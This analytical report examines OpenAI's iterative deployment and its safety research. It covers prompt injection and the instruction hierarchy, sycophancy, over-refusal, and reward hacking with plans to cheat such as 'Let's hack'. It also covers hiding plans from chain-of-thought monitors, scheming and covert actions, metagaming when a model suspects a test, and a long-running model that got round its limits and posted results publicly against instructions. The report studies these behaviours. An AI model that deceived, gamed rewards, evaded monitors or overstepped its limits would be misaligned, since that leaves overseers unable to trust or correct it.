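OpenAI concluded that if AI progress was continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress were discontinuous, the company could practise for the sudden arrival of AGI only by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It said it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

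The argument also requires the failures along the way to be small enough to correct, a premise OpenAI left out of it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI accepted that this might stop being true, and said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had made instead of the model itself.

OpenAI rejected working backward in this document, but several of its commitments there require it. It promised to start on safeguards before a danger had caused any harm, and gave the example of a model deceiving its operator, which nobody can prepare for without first imagining it. OpenAI also said that the Preparedness Framework, which starts from a list of severe harms, guided its hard decisions. In practice, OpenAI uses threat models to decide which releases need safeguards and learns from real use what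 they missed, which is more sensible than the method it said it followed.

### What release can and can't reveal

Learning from release works best for failures that are common and easy to see. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, people noticed at once and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Deployment can also reveal rare failures. Suppose a model fails once in every million conversations. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, so a test with 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of finding the problem. Ten million conversations with real users would produce about ten failures, but someone still has to recognise and report them, and users bear the consequences. Those consequences may not matter if the failures are bad answers about a film, but they would be disastrous if the model helped users with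 a pathogen.

Hidden failures are harder to learn from. A criminal who gets useful help from a model won't report it, and a model that behaves well whenever there are signs that it is being checked will appear safe in the records. OpenAI has mainly defended against the second problem by monitoring its models' chains of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company was becoming less able to rely on this monitoring.

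In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz found it strange to respond to serious uncertainty about a model's safety by deploying it, especially if nobody could undo the deployment. Publishing a model's weights is the simplest example of a release that can't be undone, but a release can have lasting effects even when the company keeps the weights. He pointed out that ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on AI, which OpenAI couldn't have reversed by withdrawing the product.

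Failures that appear only in more capable models are the most serious problem for the theory. However long OpenAI watched people use GPT-3, it would not have learned how a model behaves when it can work alone for days.

OpenAI stacks safeguards against failures it can't foresee, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If four independent safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends such layers, including staged release, but specifies that they should be independent. Mowshowitz doubted that they would be, because the skills that get a model past one safeguard will often get it past the others. If the four always failed together, one harmful action in ten would still succeed.

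What a company learns from a release also depends on who gets access first. OpenAI still chooses its own early users, although *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose the early users in a staged release. Users chosen this way would represent a wider range of uses and could publish unflattering results without worrying about losing access.

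Releasing a model can even make later ones less safe. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when developers train a new model on material selected through people's use of an older one, the selection acts as a hidden reward. This reward might favour behaviour the developer's safety training was meant to discourage.

### Brundage on GPT-2 and the burden of proof

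Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, praised most of the March 2025 document but accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He wrote on X that the GPT-2 release was iterative deployment, since the company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He added that none of the company's caution came from thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly.

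The record supports him. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the delay by citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam, and didn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. In its 2024 comment to the government, it described GPT-2 as a successful gradual release, in which the absence of significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full model. A year later, it cited the same release as an example of the approach it had abandoned.

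Brundage was more concerned that people who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm would demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" from anyone who wants to delay a model. Nolan quotes him calling this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

OpenAI can reply that it has not applied such a rule. The same document calls for action before risks fully materialise, and the company later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. This is a good reply for the dangers in OpenAI's Tracked Categories, but no threshold obliges OpenAI to act on other dangers, so Brundage's worry remains for those. After April 2025, for example, critics who wanted to delay a model because of persuasion risks could no longer point to a score that required a delay.

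### Mowshowitz on sudden changes

Mowshowitz agreed that releasing models was still good for safety in 2025, if OpenAI took proper precautions. He thought the safety benefit was a coincidence, because OpenAI released models mainly for commercial reasons. He disputed the premise that progress is continuous, and listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible examples of sudden change. He expected more important sudden changes later, when safety methods might stop working just as failures became more dangerous. If AI is improving exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm will respond too late.

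He also drew a different lesson from GPT-2. The fears look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in February 2019 what the full model would do in the world, and OpenAI found out while it could still stop the release.

The best defence of OpenAI's premise is that continuity allows for surprises, as long as dangerous failures appear in a minor form before they appear in a major one. OpenAI got through all the changes on Mowshowitz's list without a catastrophe, and it had warned that lessons from earlier models were not definitive. But whether it continues to avoid one depends on how much changes between releases. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems differed so little from one another.

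OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has since made the premise harder to defend. He wrote that, on the current path, the next few years would probably bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023, and he described the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise it. A developer can make these jumps smaller by training more slowly and widening access gradually. Continuity therefore depends partly on OpenAI continuing to choose smaller steps, and its competitors give it reasons not to. Mowshowitz's condition was that a company must also use iterative deployment to work out when to stop.

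### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the fullest test of the theory so far. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, and monitored how it behaved. The same model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry.

The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around its limits. In one case, OpenAI had told it to report its results only inside the company, but it also had instructions from a public project to post results on a public site, and it posted them there.

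OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which its models had been bad at.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because each step might look acceptable on its own.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

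OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had not seen the model get round the safeguards in any serious way.

OpenAI presented this as a success for iterative deployment, with good reason. Only a limited group had access, so the company found the problem before giving the model to customers. OpenAI also found that the model behaved more safely in real use when it did better on the new evaluations. The theory predicts this result, although OpenAI gave no figures for it.

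The other reading is that people outside the company were affected before OpenAI understood its own model. They suffered no obvious harm, since the model had posted a faster way to train small language models. OpenAI removed the submission quickly, but other participants in the project had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries. OpenAI couldn't take the information back, and next time the information might be dangerous. In the same month the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, a much more serious case of OpenAI learning from something that harmed outsiders.

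Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute had warned Nolan in 2025 that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers had fully dealt with it. The July case partly supports his warning, but it doesn't show that real use was the only way to learn. The public posting happened during an internal evaluation, so a better-isolated test might have revealed the same persistence without affecting anyone. The replay is also limited evidence, because it covered failures OpenAI already knew about and couldn't recreate them exactly.

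Both readings are partly right, and the July case supports a narrower theory than the one OpenAI published in 2025. Mowshowitz distinguishes open iterative deployment from closed deployment, which gives a developer better options if something goes wrong. The case is good evidence for closed deployment with close monitoring, but offers little support for public release. It is also evidence against the premise that the present system resembles the next, since OpenAI had little warning from earlier models of what this one would do.

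### The dispute in late 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and criticized iterative deployment in The Atlantic. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as systems became more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

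Robinson's first claim is hard to dispute, since a company can't learn from failures that never happen. But more testing before release wouldn't prevent every failure, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests. His argument about scale is stronger. Trial and error is reasonable while each error is small, and by 2026 OpenAI could no longer assume that. OpenAI's own *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published five days before his essay, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. OpenAI took aviation and nuclear power as models, but doubted that AI could yet match their rigour because each new level of capability brought new complexity.

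By November OpenAI planned to contain models during research, then test their alignment and monitor them closely when staff used them. The company still learns from use, but much of that learning now happens before the public sees a model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, a policy analyst who joined the company in 2026, expects the most consequential decisions to be made before release too. Regulations that apply only after a model's release wouldn't cover those decisions.

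## Research on models in use, 2024 to 2026

To learn from its releases, OpenAI has to turn what users and attackers do into new training and tests. Between April 2024 and August 2025, its researchers published four training methods that served this purpose. Alex Beutel co-wrote all four papers, and two of his co-authors, Saachi Jain and Mia Glaese, were leading OpenAI's safety teams by the summer of 2026. Most of this work came after the Superalignment team ended, but the first paper came out a month before, so the work didn't begin as a replacement for that team.

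### Ranking instructions by who gave them

A chatbot reads a developer's system message, which sets up the application, and a user's requests, and it may also read emails or web pages written by strangers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models were easy to attack because they gave all this text the same authority. For example, if a user asks an email assistant to read out the latest message, and the message contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the assistant might obey. Researchers call this attack a prompt injection.

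The instruction hierarchy ranks the system message first, the user's message second, and text from tools such as a web browser last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. The team taught this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of artificial examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

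The model's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the team had deliberately excluded jailbreaks from the training data. But it also ignored or refused some harmless requests. Outside researchers have since extended the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of instructions and treats violations of the top levels as more serious.

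### Putting the rules into the reward, then into the model

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) addresses two problems with human feedback. When contractors get vague instructions, they rely on their own judgement. Some had favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people elsewhere. The company also has to pay for new labels when the rules change.

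The team broke its rules into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grading model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. The team chose the weights w so that the rewards ranked artificial examples correctly. They needed only 518 hand-labelled answers to adjust the grader's instructions.

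On a measure that combined safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful and 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. Training on human labels therefore produced a lower score than no safety training at all, apparently because the model refused so many harmless requests. The method does need a capable grader, as the largest one judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

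With rule-based rewards, the model still had to work out the rules from its scores. Melody Guan and her colleagues gave it the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the training, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show a model the relevant safety rules along with each prompt, and record its chain of thought and its answer. A reward model that can consult the rules filters out poor examples.
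3. Delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the recorded reasoning and answers. To do this, it has to learn what the rules say.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, to improve the way the model reasons.

In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. OpenAI's o1 decoded the request, noted in its chain of thought that the user was trying to trick it, checked the policy and refused.

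OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions that looked dangerous. This was an advance, since safety training usually improves one at the expense of the other. However, only o1 reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the rules. OpenAI later adapted the method to reduce scheming and built its next safety method on it.

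### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to judge what the user wants. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found this judgment easy to get around. They asked o3 for the electrical details of igniting a firework material from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information.

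The team therefore trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer. The model could answer fully, give only safe, general information, or refuse and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and from 0 to 1 for safety (s), and the reward was h × s. With invented numbers, a useful but clearly dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative, with h = 0.5 and s = 1, gets 0.5.

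This formula lets a model trade some safety for usefulness. An answer with h = 0.9 and a minor violation, say s = 0.7, scores 0.63, which is higher than the safe alternative. The method's strictness therefore depends on how heavily the grader marks down borderline answers.

To test the method, the team trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, but it is weaker evidence because those models differed in many other ways. Across the experiments, safe-completion training also made answers more helpful and the remaining failures less severe.

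*ALTSTEER* (2026), by researchers outside OpenAI, instead keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive. OpenAI has extended safe completions to conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT praise almost any idea, including harmful ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

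OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, covering correctness, safety, helpfulness and other qualities. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Leike and his colleagues had warned in 2022 about rewarding what people like instead of what is right.

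OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

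By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Ordinary misbehaviour could therefore block a launch, much as weapons and hacking risks could under the Preparedness Framework, although the revised framework, published ten days before the update, had no category for it.

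### Users in distress, and teenagers

OpenAI concluded from the episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and in September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. OpenAI had already been working with mental health experts since at least the spring of 2024, but the lawsuit and the inquiry gave it strong reasons to expand the research and publish results.

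In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often users showed signs of distress, and of how much an update to GPT-5 had helped:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's hard test, before and after the GPT-5 update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
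| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

Altman had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. From that figure, Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that 0.07% of users was about 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% is 1.2 million. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people seeking mental health help from ChatGPT, but OpenAI had counted people who showed possible signs of illness, whatever they were asking about.

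Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million messages would contain about 100 real cases, and the detector would find 99 of them along with roughly 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change considerably as its methods improved.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of progress than the test scores. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance from cases its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would therefore have scored better on them. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they found that the new model gave about 40% to 50% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. OpenAI added emotional reliance and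 mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

Some dangers become visible only across several conversations, as when a person mentions wanting to hurt someone one day and asks an ordinary-looking question the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries". A specialised model writes these short notes about earlier warning signs, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In tests across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so it's hard to know how often the model still failed. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a false note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous.

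The October 2025 figures don't separate teenagers from adults. Much of the published work on young people consists of rules and product protections. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a ban on promoting dangerous challenges to minors and automated systems that detect child sexual abuse material. A "community safety report" with further protections for teenagers followed in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. In November the company released guidance for other developers and a tool for detecting abuse material (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

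### Turning conversations into tests

The sycophancy episode showed that a company can miss a problem if nobody has written a test for it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a partial remedy. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used this way, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders look for bad behaviour in the new answers, and OpenAI uses the results to estimate how common it will be. After the release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on real conversations to check its forecast.

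The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, and made others retrospectively for earlier models. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time.

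The method would also have caught "calculator hacking" before release. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

Models also rarely recognise the simulation as a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of those from some traditional tests. This makes it less likely that a model will behave well only because it recognises a test, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

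OpenAI also simulated the internal release of GPT-5.5, using 120,000 sessions in which its employees had worked with coding agents. A second model imitated the agents' tools, so the experiment couldn't affect live systems. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still needs targeted tests for the rarest failures. Outside auditors can't see private conversations. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Auditors could probably still catch large changes with that level of error.

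OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a method for choosing which conversations to examine. It combines logistic classifiers with slower reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety tests, according to a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog. A logistic classifier is a simple formula that can score millions of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, with little computing. The word "Recursively" suggests that the reasoning models' judgments help the classifier choose the next batch. A sample selected this way can't show how common a failure is, but it should find rare failures with much less computing.

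### Alignment research or product quality?

Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account of the update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic to a good report on a service outage, but for a "personality bug". Much of this research resembles quality control, because fewer needless refusals and better answers to distressed users make ChatGPT a better product whether or not they help anyone control a superintelligence. Safe-completion training rewards a model only for its final answer, so a model with hidden goals could receive the full reward.

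This work was arguably alignment research because some of the training carried over to cases it had not covered. The instruction hierarchy made the model more resistant to jailbreaks it had not seen in training, and OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment also worked in unfamiliar situations. An OpenAI co-founder thought deliberative alignment "may apply to AGI and beyond" (The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach "may apply to AGI"*). Sycophancy was also misalignment by OpenAI's own definition, because its published guidelines for its models discourage it.

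OpenAI's long-running model of July 2026 wrongly followed a public project's instructions over OpenAI's own, although the instruction hierarchy was meant to settle such conflicts. Training that works in a short chat may therefore fail when a model works alone for a long time.

Deployment simulation seems most likely to remain useful for much more capable models, because researchers don't have to know in advance which failure to look for, and it has already worked with coding agents. But its graders sometimes rely on the chain of thought to recognise misbehaviour, and a much more capable model may receive tasks unlike any in the old conversations. Deliberative alignment seems less likely to remain useful, since a model can learn to reason about a rule without adopting it as a goal. Safe completions and the work on distress are mainly valuable for the people using ChatGPT now.

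## The return to published misalignment research, 2025 to mid-2026

In March 2025, nine months after the last Superalignment papers, OpenAI began publishing studies on models that cheat, deceive people or work against their overseers. Several of these studies depended on reasoning models, which OpenAI hadn't yet released when the Superalignment team ended.

### Reading a model's plan to cheat

Reasoning models came out of research on making AI more capable. Pachocki recalls that the first convincing results came in mid-2023 from a project called RLSlow, around the time OpenAI announced Superalignment. The models' long chains of thought sometimes let safety researchers read why a model had done something.

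Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes how they gave coding tasks to an unreleased reasoning model and had GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, read its chain of thought. The reasoning model sometimes ended a program early and reported success, or produced files that had the right names but didn't work. Its chain of thought often included explicit plans to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

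The team then tried penalising the model when GPT-4o found such thoughts. The model's results improved a little, but it still cheated often, and GPT-4o could no longer detect its plans to do so. The researchers advised other developers to avoid putting strong pressure on chains of thought until they understood the effects better, even if this meant losing a small performance gain.

Penalizing a model for bad thoughts rewards any chain of thought that looks good to the monitor, and the model can produce one either by dropping its plan to cheat or by not writing the plan down. RLHF has a similar weakness, since it rewards answers that look good to human raters. Developers can still read the chain of thought to find and fix training tasks that reward cheating. But if they train the model directly on the monitor's verdicts, the monitor may no longer detect cheating.

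OpenAI's later CoT-Control study found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which gave some reassurance that they wouldn't easily hide their plans. That may not last, since Park, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Says No Lab Has Solved Alignment*, describes a collapse in how well people could monitor Astra by September 2026.

In December 2025 OpenAI published another way to learn about misbehaviour without teaching a model to hide it. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) explains that GPT-5 Thinking first answers a question as usual, then receives a second instruction to write a "confession" stating what its answer was supposed to achieve, whether it did, and where the model was unsure. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so a model that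 has cheated doesn't protect that reward by denying it.

In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all test cases, not just those in which the model broke its instructions. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

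In one experiment, a weak grader scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit this grader, so its answers scored higher even as a stronger grader rated them worse. The model could have exploited the weak grader in its confessions too, but these became more accurate, apparently because admitting what it had done was easier than inventing a story that would satisfy the grader.

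When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. This suggests that deliberate lying was uncommon in the tests, but it also limits the method, since a model can't confess to a fault it hasn't recognised. VentureBeat quotes the researchers' view that confessions are "not a complete solution". The experiments were fairly small, and a more capable model might more easily invent a convincing story.

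### How a narrow fault spreads

In June 2025 another OpenAI team studied why misbehaviour that a model learns in one task sometimes spreads to unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues, who were outside OpenAI, had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions that weren't about code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that other kinds of bad training data had the same effect. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. Models trained on wrong answers in any one subject became broadly misaligned, while those trained on right answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing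 a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning could cause the same problem, even though the model sees no example answers and gets only a score for each attempt. A score contains very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some idea of a misaligned character. This was supported by the chains of thought, where OpenAI's o3-mini often reasoned about how ChatGPT should answer, but after training that rewarded wrong answers, sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona.

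To look for this character inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Dupré la Tour and others had worked on for Superalignment. This one had 2.1 million latents. The search had four steps:

1. Run the original model and the misaligned model on the same 44 questions, and record how active each latent is.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
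3. Test whether each latent affects behaviour. If **a** is the list of numbers that records the model's activity at one layer, and **v** is the direction associated with a latent, replace **a** with **a** + c**v**. A positive c should make the original model misbehave, and a negative c should make the misaligned model behave better.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the latents that pass this test.

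The team focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects. The strongest responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role, so the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others.

The latent also gave an earlier warning than the team's behavioural tests. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already much more active, though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned behaviour appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

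The damage was easy to reverse. The team retrained the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using 120 correct health answers instead reduced the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour stayed above its original level. Wang and colleagues warned that light retraining might not work on other kinds of misalignment. Their model had developed its faults in a short period of training, and that training had not rewarded it for hiding them.

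This was also a fairly easy test for the sparse autoencoder, because the team already knew which behaviour to look for and could recognise it with an automatic grader. Even so, Wang and colleagues made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. Nanda and colleagues had disappointing results with detectors, so sparse autoencoders may be better for suggesting what has changed between two models than for monitoring a single model continuously.

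In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

If models learn to imitate villains from their training text, stories about well-behaved AI might make them behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested this between pretraining and reasoning training. It compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI chose the right action, one on 230,000 in which an AI chose the wrong action, and one on neither. All three then received the same reasoning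 training, with no safety training that might obscure the effect.

The results were mostly negative. The stories had the expected effects on answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations, but the effects largely disappeared in more realistic tests. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In chat tests, models given either kind of story did at least as well as models given none, and on one benchmark the model given stories about misbehaving AI did better than the one given stories about well-behaved AI.

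The researchers had no good explanation for this. They suggested that training on any text about alignment might help a model recognise failures, so that later training works better, or that the documents might have made the models better at detecting tests. They tried only one dataset, so other texts might still help. But the experiment is evidence against the simple idea that a model will behave like the AI characters in its training data.

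### Training models not to scheme

Emergent misalignment is usually obvious to anyone who talks to the model, but scheming is harder to study because the model is trying to hide it. In September 2025 OpenAI published a study of scheming with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers thought current models couldn't yet carry out full schemes, so they measured "covert actions" such as lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on tests.

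They trained o3 and o4-mini by deliberative alignment, using rules that banned covert actions and required the models to be open about problems. They included harmless requests to keep the models from learning to refuse too much. In 26 tests, covering more than 180 situations that mostly differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, Particle.news' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models* reports that deception fell only by about half in scenarios representing real ChatGPT use.

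The trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the chains of thought. Removing these statements made covert actions more common, and adding them made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement therefore came from models behaving better when they suspected a test, and that part may not carry over to ordinary use. It's unclear how much of the thirtyfold fall this explains.

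In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Safety training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts could bring it back. They also trained a safety-trained model further for performance alone, and its covert actions increased again. A developer that keeps improving a model may therefore need to repeat both the safety training and the tests.

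In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo reported that o3's suspicion of tests had grown during training meant only to make it more capable. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% before any safety training began. The researchers called the broader pattern "metagaming", which means reasoning about who might be checking the work or what might earn a reward, beyond what the task mentions. A model might learn to do this because it helps with many kinds of task.

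Safety training didn't reliably remove metagaming. In one test, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the later stages of o3's training, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had become better motivated or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses.

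The researchers found no "bad boy" or similar personas in o3's reasoning when it misbehaved. Scheming and emergent misalignment may therefore have different causes, and a monitor that looks for the toxic persona might miss a model that behaves badly for other reasons.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

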